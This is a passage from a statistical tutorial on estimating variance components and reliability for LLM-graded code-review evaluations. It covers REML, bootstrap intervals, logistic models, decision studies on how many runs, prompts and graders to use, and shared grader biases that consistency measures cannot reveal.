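| Reliability with another prompt | 0.70 | 0.76 |

Truncation changes only one component, whereas REML fits all of them together. Once the prompt component is zero, the closeness of the two prompt averages becomes evidence that the interaction is small. REML therefore pools the two sums of squares, and (0.333 + 3.167)/3 = 1.167 replaces 1.583 in the other subtractions. Both 0.70 and 0.76 are estimates, and three pull requests are too few to tell which is closer to the true value. Anyone publishing a coefficient should therefore name the estimator and list the components it set to zero.

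REML's main advantage is that it can use incomplete data. A simple ANOVA formula requires every cell to be present and to have the same number of runs. Henderson's Method 1, the technique in Smith and Kline's tutorial, extends the ANOVA approach to uneven data by calculating each coefficient in the expected mean squares from the actual cell counts and solving the equations simultaneously. It assumes that every effect is random, and if an effect is fixed, the estimates for the others are biased. Uneven designs also allow many estimators of this kind, with no clear basis for choosing the best. *Analysis of variance*, a paper that favors Bayesian methods for hierarchical models, also describes the classical calculation as complicated for unbalanced designs.

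### Missing cells and unequal numbers of comments

The pattern of missing scores matters as much as their number. Unless two graders score some of the same pull requests, no estimator can separate the strictness of a grader from the weakness of the pull requests it scored. *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs* (2023) tested ANOVA estimates in simulations of studies where several readers assess the same cases. When more than 40% of the data were missing, ANOVA could not always estimate one of the variances of interest. Missing scores degraded the estimates less when they came in matching pairs.

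Messing notes that REML handles missing cells with reduced precision, but did not include missing cells in the simulations that tested the method. REML also relies on an assumption about why scores are missing. If a grader fails on long pull requests and the statistical model includes their length, the remaining scores can still give sound estimates. The estimates will be biased if the grader fails on the reviews it would have scored lowest, for reasons not recorded in the data.

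Unequal numbers of comments create a similar problem. Suppose one review has one comment and another has nine, and each comment's score has noise variance σ². The two review averages then have noise variances of σ² and σ²/9, and the mean of these is 0.56σ². A review with 1.8 comments would have the same noise variance, and 1.8 is the harmonic mean of 1 and 9, not their ordinary mean of 5. This is why torch_measure uses the harmonic mean when cells have different numbers of runs. REML uses the separate counts, so it gives the average of nine comments more weight than the single comment.

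Neither method corrects for a link between the number of comments and their quality. If a reviewer adds many weak comments whenever its confidence is low, long reviews differ from short ones in more than precision. Giving each review a single score, as described earlier for precision, avoids mixing the two differences.

Pooling runs from different temperatures can distort the run component. In one of Messing's simulations, the true run variance was 0.005 at temperature zero, 0.04 at 0.7 and 0.08 at 1. A single REML fit returned a weighted average of the three variances, many times the value at temperature zero. Separate fits for each temperature recovered all three to within 0.3%. A grader's run variance at temperature zero should therefore be estimated from runs at that temperature alone.

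### Two or three graders

Three graders, like three prompt wordings, give only two degrees of freedom for differences in overall severity, however many pull requests they score. If severity is normally distributed across graders, a 95% interval for its variance runs from about a quarter of the estimate to about 40 times it. In the conversation study by Zhu and colleagues, each grader's average for Qwen covers 800 answers, so they subtract only about 0.0015 for noise from Qwen's grader component of 0.95, but five graders are still a small sample of all possible graders.

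The interaction between items and graders has many more degrees of freedom, 140 × 2 = 280 for Messing's 141 safety items and three graders, but these reflect only how well the study measured disagreement among those three models. Other models may disagree more or less. Messing repeated the analysis on 24 of the items with three trios of graders. The interaction accounted for 24% of the variance with the original trio, 28% with three open-weight models, and 61% with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. No interval calculated from a single trio would reliably cover that range.

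A common compromise is to treat the graders' overall severity as fixed and estimate only the interactions as random components. Messing's model does this for graders and temperatures. A team can then report each grader's severity instead of a poorly estimated variance.

A Bayesian hierarchical model keeps the graders random and shows how uncertain the component is. It combines the data with a prior distribution, which assigns a plausibility to each value before the data are considered, to produce a posterior distribution over all the components. Messing mentions half-t priors, which allow only nonnegative values, as a way to avoid estimates of exactly zero. In the example with three pull requests, this model would give a range of possible prompt variances instead of the single value 0.

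The prior strongly influences the estimates when there are only two or three graders. If the graders clearly disagree, the data can rule out very small differences in severity, but they provide little information about how large the differences might be among other models. On a ten-point scale, a prior under which graders differ by about one point will pull the upper end of the posterior toward that size. The team should refit the model with the prior's scale halved and doubled. If the coefficient changes enough to alter the decision, the study needs more graders, because the result depends on the choice of prior.

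### Yes-or-no verdicts

A team can code a verdict as 1 or 0 and analyze it with the same formulas as a numerical score. This is called a linear probability model. Its components add up to the variance of the verdicts themselves, so the team can use them directly to predict the error of an average pass rate. But the model assumes the same run variance for every verdict, while the actual variance is p(1 − p) for a verdict with pass probability p. The model can also predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Messing considers it adequate when between 30% and 70% of the verdicts are positive.

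A logistic mixed model avoids both problems by adding the effects on the scale of log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], whose unit is the logit. This scale stretches differences in probability near 0 and 1. A change from 0.5 to 0.6 is 0.41 logits, whereas a change from 0.99 to 0.999 is 2.31 logits, though it affects only nine verdicts in a thousand.

Messing fitted both models to the safety verdicts, 94% of which were "safe", and to the forced choices between political texts.

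| Component | Safety, linear | Safety, logistic | Forced choice, linear | Forced choice, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items × graders | 44.2% | 87.0% | 37.8% | 37.5% |
| Residual | 28.5% | 1.8% | 39.8% | 19.1% |
| Items within categories | 17.9% | 7.2% | 16.7% | 33.0% |
| Items × prompts | 4.0% | 2.8% | 4.7% | 7.9% |

The linear shares differ slightly from those given earlier because they leave out the fixed effects. The largest component in the safety data stays the largest when the model changes, but the residual falls from second place to fourth there, and from first to third in the forced choices. Messing concludes that the ranking of the components survives the change of model, but the residual's fall is substantial for anyone interested in run noise.

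The residual's share changes because the logistic model fixes the residual variance at π²/3, or about 3.29, instead of estimating it, and the other components are measured against that constant. If 3.29 is 1.8% of the total in the safety data, the total variance is about 180 and the interaction variance about 160, which is a standard deviation of nearly 13 logits. A logit of 5 corresponds to a probability of 99.3%, so most of the fitted probabilities must be very close to 0 or 1, where a finite number of verdicts can hardly distinguish 8 logits from 20. The interaction's 87% share therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the effects are normally distributed.

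The linear figure describes how much the verdicts vary, and the logistic figure describes an underlying tendency to pass a comment, so neither 44% nor 87% is the "real" share. A team that wants to know how many verdicts would change, or how precise a pass rate is, needs the variance of the verdicts. The logistic scale is more useful for studying what makes a grader more or less likely to pass a comment, especially when pass rates are extreme.

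The team can combine the two by fitting the logistic model, converting its results to a pass probability for each cell, and then dividing the variance of these probabilities among pull requests, graders and interactions. Stanford AIMS Lab shows that these parts and the average run variance add up exactly to the variance of the verdicts.

Ratings from 1 to 5 also have limits at both ends, and the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. A cumulative-link model, which extends the logistic model to ordered ratings, estimates the threshold between each pair of neighboring grades. Stanford AIMS Lab considers treating ratings as ordinary numbers usually defensible if there are at least five roughly evenly spaced grades. Zhu and colleagues treat them this way because the linear model gives simple formulas for planning an evaluation.

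### Resampling whole pull requests

Every estimated component needs an interval. In the worked example, the run variance of 0.167 has the most degrees of freedom, but its 95% interval is still 0.07 to 0.81 if the noise is normal. Reliability depends on ratios of components, which are even harder to estimate. Mondal and Patra (2026), in *Estimating ratio of variance components in a balanced one-way random effect model*, study the ratio of between-group to within-group variance. They derive improved estimators and compare several kinds of interval, including bootstrap and Bayesian ones. The usual ANOVA and maximum-likelihood estimators of this ratio can be negative, and other estimators have a smaller average squared error.

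A bootstrap draws many new datasets from the original one, estimates the components in each and uses the spread of the estimates as an interval for each component. Repeated runs on one pull request are not independent, as in Kwon's experiment, so the bootstrap should draw whole pull requests, each with all its reviews, graders, prompts and runs.

The bootstrap in torch_measure works this way:

1. It draws as many objects of measurement as the study contains, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all.
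2. It gives every copy a new label. Otherwise, two copies of a pull request with two runs would become one pull request with four runs.
3. It estimates all the components again and stores them.
4. After 2,000 repetitions, by default, it reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates for each component.

A team can calculate Eρ² from each stored set of components and take the middle 95% of those values as its interval.

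If pull requests are grouped by repository, the team should draw whole repositories instead, for the same reason. For SWR-Bench, the team would draw from 12 projects rather than 1,000 pull requests. The interval is wider because 12 projects provide little information about other projects.

The method works badly with very few units. With three pull requests, one draw in nine contains the same pull request three times and so shows no variance between pull requests. On average, before any truncation, the resampled variance between n units is (n − 1)/n times the original estimate, which makes it a third too low with three units and 8% too low with twelve. Drawing only pull requests or repositories also keeps the same graders and prompts in every dataset, so the interval does not include the uncertainty from having chosen those graders. Resampling three graders would not solve this, because three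 units are too few.

A parametric bootstrap is an alternative when there are few graders or prompts. It simulates new effects and noise from the fitted model, then re-estimates the components. In Messing's simulations with few levels, such as three prompts, intervals for the average score contained the true value only 80% to 90% of the time when they treated the estimated components as exact. The parametric bootstrap raised this to the intended 95%.

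For the 54,000 political ratings, Messing's parametric bootstrap gave intervals of 0.110 to 0.112 for the residual, 0.130 to 0.187 for the interaction between items and graders, and 0 to 0.018 for a prompt component estimated at 0.000. If the fitted prompt component is zero, the bootstrap simulates every dataset with no average prompt effect, so the last interval shows only how large an estimate chance could produce.

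### A model formula and software

The function lmer, in the package lme4 for the statistical language R, fits these models by REML. For the nested code-review design with one prompt wording, its formula is:

```
score ~ 1 + (1 | reviewer) + (1 | pr) + (1 | reviewer:pr)
          + (1 | review) + (1 | grader) + (1 | reviewer:grader)
          + (1 | pr:grader) + (1 | reviewer:pr:grader)
          + (1 | review:grader)
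```

Each term in parentheses specifies one variance component, and a colon marks a combination of factors. The "review" label identifies one saved output of one reviewer on one pull request, so its component is the variance between review runs. The residual is the variance between grading runs if graders scored at least some saved reviews more than once. If every grader scored every review only once, the team has to delete the last term, and the residual will contain both that term's variance and the variance between grading runs.

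Labels must be unique across the dataset. If each repository numbers its pull requests from 1, the software will treat every pull request numbered 1 as the same one. The terms `(1 | repo) + (1 | reviewer:repo)` add the main effects of repositories and their interaction with reviewers. Prompts that all graders share need `(1 | prompt)` and its interactions, while prompts tuned for each grader need `(1 | grader:prompt)` instead. To treat a few graders as fixed, the team replaces `(1 | grader)` with `grader` and keeps the interactions. For yes-or-no verdicts, `glmer`, from the same package, fits the logistic version of the model.

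This model has too many components for a small study, and lmer will often estimate several of them as zero. Messing recommends reporting these zero estimates openly. Stanford AIMS Lab names NumPyro and PyMC as Python libraries for a Bayesian version.

Several programs are specific to generalizability theory. NCME's slides cover one of these, GENOVA, alongside lmer. Smith and Kline compare G-String_V with urGENOVA, a relative of GENOVA. urGENOVA accepts missing and uneven data, but users must calculate the coefficients themselves. G-String_V calculates the coefficients but does not accept missing data.

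Newer packages, such as the R package aiEvalR, are designed for AI evaluation. *The Generalizability-Theory Core* demonstrates aiEvalR on 20 simulated cases, crossed with three prompts, two models and two runs. The package estimates the variance components, then predicts both coefficients for other designs. In the demonstration, run 1 has the same effect on every case. This suits runs that are occasions, such as a wave of calls made on one day, but not runs that are replicates, which are nested within each combination of case, prompt and model.

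The torch_measure package handles only two crossed factors plus repeated runs, rejects data with empty cells and does not yet implement REML. With one run per cell, it reports a residual of zero and assigns the combined interaction and residual variance to the interaction. It flags the residual as unidentifiable but the interaction as identifiable, so a user could mistake run noise for stable disagreement.

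## How many runs, prompts, graders and pull requests are needed?

Once a team has estimated its variance components, it can calculate how precise an evaluation will be before paying for it. The D study below is for a team that wants to rank code reviewers and gives them all the same pull requests, graders and prompts. Its variance components are invented and describe single scores.

| Source | Component | Variance |
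|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | σ²(v) | 0.40 |
| Reviewer × pull request | σ²(vp) | 0.90 |
| Review run | σ²(r:vp) | 0.60 |
| Reviewer × grader | σ²(vm) | 0.10 |
| Reviewer × prompt | σ²(vt) | 0.05 |
| Reviewer × pull request × grader | σ²(vpm) | 0.30 |
| Residual, here only grading-run noise | σ²(e) | 0.20 |

If every other interaction is zero, the relative error variance is

σ²(δ) = 0.90/nₚ + 0.60/(nₚnᵣ) + 0.10/nₘ + 0.05/nₜ + 0.30/(nₚnₘ) + 0.20/(nₚnᵣnₘnₜnₑ)

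with nₚ pull requests, nᵣ review runs, nₘ graders, nₜ prompts and nₑ grading runs. With 50 pull requests and one of everything else, the six terms are

0.018 + 0.012 + 0.100 + 0.050 + 0.006 + 0.004 = 0.190

and Eρ² is 0.40/0.59 = 0.68. Grading-run noise has twice the variance of the reviewer × grader interaction in a single score, but only a twenty-fifth of it in the average, because 50 pull requests divide the noise and leave the interaction whole.

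The next table gives the cost of several designs for each reviewer tested, counting one call for each review and one for each grading.

| Design, with 50 pull requests unless stated | Reviews + gradings | Error variance | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of everything else | 50 + 50 = 100 | 0.190 | 0.68 |
| 2 grading runs | 50 + 100 = 150 | 0.188 | 0.68 |
| 2 prompts | 50 + 100 = 150 | 0.163 | 0.71 |
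| 2 graders | 50 + 100 = 150 | 0.135 | 0.75 |
| 3 graders, each with the same 2 prompts | 50 + 300 = 350 | 0.091 | 0.81 |
| 10 grading runs | 50 + 500 = 550 | 0.186 | 0.68 |
| 10 review runs, each graded once | 500 + 500 = 1,000 | 0.176 | 0.69 |
| 500 pull requests | 500 + 500 = 1,000 | 0.154 | 0.72 |

The three designs with 150 calls differ in how they use the 50 extra gradings. A second run halves only the last term of the formula. A second prompt also halves the reviewer × prompt term, and a second grader halves every term that contains nₘ. So if graders cost the same and the ranking has to hold for other graders too, adding a grader always reduces the error at least as much as a rerun.

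If a company will only ever use one grader and one prompt, both are fixed, so their variance components (0.10 and 0.05) count as signal. Eρ² for the cheapest design is then 0.55/0.59 = 0.93, and the company has no reason to pay for a second grader.

The rotation that Zhu and colleagues propose gives a team most of the benefit of several graders without extra calls. If three graders and two prompts take turns over the 50 pull requests, in the same order for every reviewer, the error variance is

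(0.90 + 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.20)/50 + 0.10/3 + 0.05/2 = 0.098

and Eρ² is 0.80 for 100 calls, compared with 0.81 for the 350 calls of the crossed design. The order has to be the same for every reviewer, because otherwise one reviewer may get the strict grader on more pull requests than another. The rotated scores are also a poor G study, since no two graders score the same review.

### The ceiling with one grader

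More pull requests do not reduce the reviewer × grader term, so Eρ² has a ceiling when there is only one grader. If the team averages over many prompt wordings, that ceiling is

σ²(v) / [σ²(v) + σ²(vm)] = 0.40/0.50 = 0.80

A single random prompt adds its own 0.05 to the denominator and lowers the ceiling to 0.73.

The cost of more precision rises steeply near the ceiling. With one grader and one prompt in the example, the terms that depend on pull requests add up to 2.00/nₚ, so reaching a target E takes

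nₚ = 2.00 / [0.40(1 − E)/E − 0.15]

pull requests. That is 94 for a target of 0.70, 360 for 0.72 and 1,160 for 0.725. For 0.73 the denominator is negative and no number is enough.

In September 2026, Anand published measurements of this ceiling from about 350,000 judgements. The main design had 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). Nine graders scored the systems' answers three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from three public benchmarks of general assistance, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Anand chose a fourth set of questions because systems' scores on them had differed widely in a trial.

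| Questions | Ceiling, all nine graders | Ceiling, six current graders | Graders needed for 0.80, from the nine | Graders needed for 0.80, from the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Anand's selection | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns assume 30 questions and three grading runs. The nine graders include a deliberately weak one, an outdated one, and a duplicate of one model that Anand accessed through another provider. Excluding these three raises every ceiling, so a ceiling depends on the graders as well as the benchmark. The estimates are also uncertain. For MT-Bench with current graders, the 95% interval is 0.68 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether a single current grader could reach 0.80 with enough questions.

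The second copy's disagreement with the original over particular systems was only 1.4% to 5.0% of the disagreement between different current models, so a team gains little by reaching one model through several providers. In a separate test of five open-weight graders, models from different families disagreed about twice as much as models from the same family. Anand also checked the division by nₘ by averaging graders in groups of two or three. The interaction variance fell almost exactly as the formula predicts, with a median ratio of observed to predicted variance of 1.01.

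What counts as a reviewer also affects the ceiling. When Anand ranked the 14 models instead of the 42 combinations of model and configuration, the nine-grader ceiling for MT-Bench fell from 0.600 to 0.404, because differences between configurations of the same model no longer counted as signal. A team that ranks language models across several review tools should likewise expect a lower ceiling than one that ranks specific model-tool pairs.

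### The smallest difference an evaluation can detect

Eρ² doesn't tell a team whether a gap of half a point between two reviewers is real. The minimum detectable difference does, in the units of the score. For two reviewers tested on the same pull requests, graders and prompts, Anand calculates it as

MDD₉₅ ≈ 1.96 × √(2σ²(δ))

The 2 accounts for the error in both reviewers' averages. In the worked example, the MDD is 1.21 points for the cheapest design and 0.84 points with three graders and two prompts.

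If the true difference equals the MDD, the measured difference will fall below that threshold about half the time. A team that wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference should replace 1.96 with 2.80, which gives MDDs of 1.73 and 1.19 points.

The MDD has the advantage of not depending on σ²(v), which is hard to estimate when few reviewers are tested. In Anand's data, the interval for the MDD was about ±7% of the estimate, while the interval for the variance between systems was wider than the estimate itself.

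For one grader, one run and 30 questions, Anand's MDDs are 0.58 points for AlpacaEval 2, 0.63 for MT-Bench, 0.71 for Arena-Hard and 1.24 for the selected questions. They range from 0.41 to 1.24 when each benchmark uses its usual number of questions. The published components for MT-Bench imply that unlimited grading runs would lower its MDD from 0.63 only to about 0.61, while doubling the questions would lower it to 0.56 and adding a second grader to about 0.48.

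Improvements in published papers are often smaller than this. Anand collected 60 that could be converted to a scale from 0 to 5, and their median was 0.28 points. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench were below 0.54, the benchmark's MDD with its full 80 questions. The 17 may still be real, because the MDD comes from Anand's own rubric, which is less precise than MT-Bench's, and it treats the grader as random. A paper that claims only a higher score from one named grader has to account for less error, although its result may not hold with another grader.

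Some differences are too small for any practical design to detect reliably. Neighboring systems in Anand's top ten differed by only 0.010 to 0.013 points on average. A single grader would put them in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, and three graders would do only slightly better.

### Changing the protocol

A better scoring procedure can raise the ceiling without extra calls. Anand scored MT-Bench answers with a general rubric and again with the benchmark's native protocol, which uses its own prompt, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding questions. On the systems, questions and eight graders common to both versions, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of graders needed for an Eρ² of 0.80 at 30 questions fell from 18 to 3.

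The native protocol changed all three elements at once, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. If the reference answers helped, a list of reference issues might also help a code-review grader, but nobody has measured this.

Asking graders which of two answers is better raised the ceiling further. Anand had four graders compare answers from 12 systems with GPT-4o mini's answers to the same 24 questions. The ceiling was 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000, and was still at least 0.954 without the oldest systems. The four graders hardly disagreed about which systems beat GPT-4o mini more often.

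This format adds an error because graders favor the answer they see first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one. Repeating the comparison in the same order would preserve this bias, so the second call should swap the answers. Even with balanced order, the MDD was 19.1 percentage points with 30 questions and one grader, and 9.8 points with AlpacaEval 2's usual 805 questions. More questions can keep improving the result when the ceiling is high, but a team still has to pay for them.

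A larger experiment gives reason to doubt that pairwise grading generally makes graders agree. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five graders judge 4,000 matches from Chatbot Arena in both orders, then compared each grader's ranking of nine systems with the ranking from human votes. The correlation with the human ranking (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings) ranged from 0.17 for one grader to 0.89 for two others.

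The graders' preferences for particular companies show the reviewer × grader interaction. GPT-6 Luna scored Anthropic's systems 24.5 percentage points higher than the voters did, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored them 11.0 points lower, a gap of about 35 points. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain its unusual results, but the largest gap among the other four graders was still 21 points. Three of the five graders did not reliably reproduce the voters' preference on 26% to 70% of the pairs of systems tested, even with samples of up to 100 verdicts per pair.

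Differences between the two studies could explain the conflict. Anand compared every system with one fairly weak opponent and used graders from two model families, while Han and Kim compared strong systems with one another and used graders from three companies. The reviewers a team is choosing between are more like the systems Han and Kim compared, so the team shouldn't assume a ceiling near 0.99 for pairwise grading of code reviews.

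A team can also choose pull requests on which reviewers differ. Variance between systems was about ten times as high on Anand's selected questions as on the MT-Bench questions (0.456 compared with 0.044). The interactions also grew, because questions that separate systems also rank them in different orders. Relative to the spread between systems, the MDD improved from 2.67 to 1.77 standard deviations. However, the average score no longer reflects performance on ordinary questions, and a set chosen with today's reviewers may not separate next year's.

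### When is a second run worth its cost?

Zhou and colleagues used the 15,840 runs of their code-generation experiment to measure how much repetition can improve a benchmark. For N problems and R runs of each, the variance of a model's average score is

(σ²_b + μ_w/R) / N

Here σ²_b is the variance between problems in the model's chance of success, and μ_w is the average variance between runs on the same problem. Infinitely many runs would remove μ_w and leave σ²_b, so repetition can reduce the variance by at most a factor of

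1 + μ_w/σ²_b

Zhou and colleagues call this factor the variance ceiling. It concerns the error in one model's score and is separate from the ceiling on Eρ². Its median across 14 models was 1.34 (range 1.05 to 1.71). The width of a confidence interval scales with the square root of the variance, so unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model with the highest ceiling.

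If new problems were free, a team should never repeat a run. Replacing two runs of one problem with one run each of two problems leaves μ_w/(NR) unchanged and halves σ²_b/N. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reaches the same result for coding agents tested on rewritten versions of a task, and Anand found a single grading run best at every budget examined. But good problems cost money. If each problem costs c_p and each run c_g, a budget B pays for N = B/(c_p + Rc_g) problems, and the variance is proportional to

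(σ²_b + μ_w/R)(c_p + Rc_g)

Only two parts of this product depend on R: σ²_b c_g R, which grows with it, and μ_w c_p/R, which shrinks. The product is smallest when the two are equal, which gives the best number of runs:

R* = √[μ_w c_p / (σ²_b c_g)]

With the typical ratio μ_w/σ²_b = 0.28, five runs per problem are best if a problem costs as much as 88 runs. The unrounded optimum R* exceeds 1 once a problem costs about 3.5 runs, but because runs come in whole numbers, a second run is worthwhile only when c_p/c_g is above 2σ²_b/μ_w, or about 7. The exact number of runs matters little. If problems cost ten times as much as assumed, using five runs instead of the best 16 widens the interval by 1.3%. If they cost a tenth as much, using five runs widens it by 9% compared with the best number.

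The figure of 1.34 does not apply to graders of code review. It comes from one set of problems, most of which a model either always or never solved, and from tests that return nearly the same verdict every time. Zhou and colleagues state that graders that vary between runs need separate treatment. Teams can still use the formula if they apply it separately to review runs and grading runs.

In the worked example, with one grader and one prompt, the run variance is 0.20, and the variance that only more pull requests can reduce is 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.30 = 1.80. A second grading run is worthwhile only if another pull request and its review cost more than 2 × 1.80/0.20 = 18 gradings.

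For review runs, the corresponding figures are 0.90 + 0.30 = 1.20 and 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80, because a new review also gets a new grading. A second review is worthwhile once preparing a pull request costs more than three graded reviews. Preparation may well cost more than that if developers have to check a list of reference issues by hand, although a team can divide the cost among all the reviewers it tests. With these components, the team should therefore often repeat the review but seldom the grading. Repeating either one doesn't affect the 0.15 that comes from having one grader and one prompt.

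### Why advice about reruns conflicts

Yagubyan recommends 10 to 20 trials per item with a majority vote, and 50 for close, high-stakes decisions. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, advise several runs of a coding agent, and as many as 36 to detect an improvement of one percentage point. By contrast, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) concludes that extra runs of the same grader add very little reliability. Messing found that repeating every call three times on a multiple-choice test wasted two thirds of the budget.

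The error formula produces both kinds of advice, depending on how many pull requests the score covers. Suppose a team wants to know which of two reviewers does better on one particular pull request. The reviewer × pull request component is then part of what the team wants to measure, and the error variance of a single graded review is

0.60 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 1.25

Ten review runs, each graded once, reduce this by 58%, to 0.53. When the team instead averages over 50 pull requests to rank the reviewers in general, the same tenfold repetition reduces the error variance by 8%, from 0.190 to 0.176.

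Yagubyan's advice concerns verdicts on single items. The two responses were also close in quality and the main trials ran at temperature 1, which made the run component large. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) shows that such noise can largely average out over many prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts ten times at temperature zero. Its verdict differed in 6.4% of comparisons between runs, with all the changes coming from ten prompts, but the same model won overall in every run. At that rate, run noise gives the win rate over 50 prompts a standard deviation of at most about 2.5 percentage points, too little to change the winner unless the two models are close.

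Bjarnason and colleagues averaged over many tasks and still recommend reruns, because they wanted to detect very small differences and treated the tasks as fixed. They collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which automatic tests grade. An agent's success rate typically varied between runs by a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two agents, each needs about

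2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5²/d²

runs through all the tasks, which is 9 for two points and 36 for one. This noise corresponds to the review-run component, so rerunning a grader would not reduce it. And 36 runs would establish only that one agent is better on these 500 tasks. A claim about other tasks has to count the agent × task interaction as error, and no number of runs reduces that.

With a single task, run noise can be larger than the differences between agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The score was the chance that the program ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. A typical pairing's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs, while the averages of all six pairings lay within 0.0095 of each other. Reliably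 telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Three runs were too few to show which agent was better, but keeping the best of three programs that obeyed the rules still gave a better program than a single attempt did.

In the study that found little value in reruns, scores for the same material had an average standard deviation of 0.095 points between two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.439 points between five different graders, about 15 times as much. The figure for different graders overstates the problem for a ranking, because it includes differences in overall severity, which cancel when the same graders score every system. But even if only a tenth of the variance between graders were interaction, it would still be over 20 times the variance between runs.

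### Runs for estimating the noise

A team needs some repeated runs to learn whether repetition is worthwhile. If a pilot study grades each review only once, the components 0.30 and 0.20 in the worked example merge into a residual of 0.50. A team that treated all of it as run noise would expect ten grading runs on one pull request to reduce it to 0.05, but 0.32 would remain. Likewise, if each pull request is reviewed only once, the 0.90 for reviewers' strengths on particular pull requests and the 0.60 for review runs merge into 1.50, and the team can't calculate R*.

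Two runs are enough to separate grading-run variance from the other sources, because two scores of the same saved review can differ only because of the grading run. More runs make the estimate more precise, but each added run helps less. In the code-generation data, the 95% interval for the variance ceiling had a median width of 0.54 with two runs per problem, 0.39 with three and 0.33 with five. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend doing a pilot with two or three runs and spending the rest of the budget on problems.

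At temperature zero, all the repeated gradings may agree. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026), which proposes giving more calls to the noisier pairings of question and grader, lists this as a limitation because identical repeats provide little or no information about the variance the method needs. Identical repeats do set an upper limit on the average run variance. If a team regrades 100 randomly chosen reviews with the cache off and no pass-or-fail verdict changes, the true rate of disagreement is probably below 3%, because a rate of 3% would produce at least one change in 95% of such tests. The run variance is half the rate of disagreement, so it is probably below 0.015. If even 0.015 would not change the choice of design, the team can stop rerunning the grader.

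The reviewer × grader component needs more caution because a pilot with five reviewers and three graders estimates it from only eight independent comparisons. A team should repeat the D study with half and double the estimate. In the worked example, the design with three graders and two prompts has an Eρ² of 0.84 if σ²(vm) is 0.05 and 0.76 if it is 0.20. If the team needs at least 0.80, it should add a fourth and fifth grader to the pilot before adding more pull requests or runs.

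## Can a consistent grader still be wrong?

Averaging over more runs, prompts and graders makes a score more precise, but the score may still be wrong. A variance decomposition compares scores only with one another, so if every run, prompt and grader shares an error, the decomposition counts that error as part of the universe score.

Suppose that all graders give extra marks to long, confident review comments. Let q be a comment's real quality and b the marks it gains from its style. The variance of the universe scores is then

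σ²(p) = σ²(q) + σ²(b) + 2cov(q, b)

In an invented example, quality has a variance of 1, the relative error variance is 0.25, and style is unrelated to quality. If style doesn't affect the scores, Eρ² is 1/1.25 = 0.80 and the scores correlate with quality at √0.80 = 0.89. If a style bias adds a variance of 0.5, Eρ² rises to 1.5/1.75 = 0.86, but the correlation with quality falls to 1/√1.75 = 0.76. A bias that adds the same amount to every comment doesn't change any of the variance components.

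An LLM reviewer can write better comments and still be worse at finding defects. On MCR-Bench, Zheng and colleagues rated the relevance, informativeness and expression of review comments and counted the defects found. GPT-5.2's comments had an average quality of 0.88 inside the tool PR-Agent and 0.72 with a direct prompt, but its F1 for finding defects was 0.31 with the tool and 0.54 without. A perfectly repeatable grader of comment quality would therefore score GPT-5.2 higher with PR-Agent, even though it did worse at finding defects.

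Graders can also share an error because they share an instruction. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used three LLM graders to sort review comments into hits on a known defect, other valid suggestions, and noise. The commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the known defects, yet the graders counted 78% of its comments as useful. The main prompt for all three graders included an instruction to choose noise "only [...] if really feel annoying or not helpful". This may have inflated the 78% figure, and comparing the three graders could not reveal any such inflation.

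A consistent grader can still be wrong if it is asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a grader of a multi-agent system that counted any statement incompatible with the facts as a hallucination, even when an agent was only reporting a teammate's mistake. Labels from three capable graders reproduced the error when scored the same way, so better models would not have fixed it.

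Some consistent errors are hidden only because the study held a facet fixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes graders with a test-retest reliability above 0.95 and a severe bias toward answers in a particular position. Swapping the order of the answers exposes that bias. But only evidence from outside the scores can expose a preference for long comments that holds under every admissible condition.

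### The same coefficient for a grader and for the truth

Zhu had such evidence because the 210 short answers were built from known parts. Each of the 15 science questions had a checklist of ten facts, and each answer contained a random selection of the facts for its question. Sentences on related topics took the place of some of the omitted facts. For each answer, every fact on the checklist therefore had a gold label, a verdict known to be correct.

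Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers at temperature 1 and returned usable verdicts for 180 of them. It was wrong on 4.72% of the verdicts, almost always by being lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the absent facts and rejected 0.1% of the present ones.

Zhu then calculated the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, a measure of internal consistency for yes-or-no items:

KR-20 = [K/(K − 1)] × [1 − Σpⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/s²]

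K is the number of checklist items, pⱼ is the share of answers that receive credit for item j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. KR-20 is Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items, so it estimates Eρ² for a design whose only facet is the checklist.

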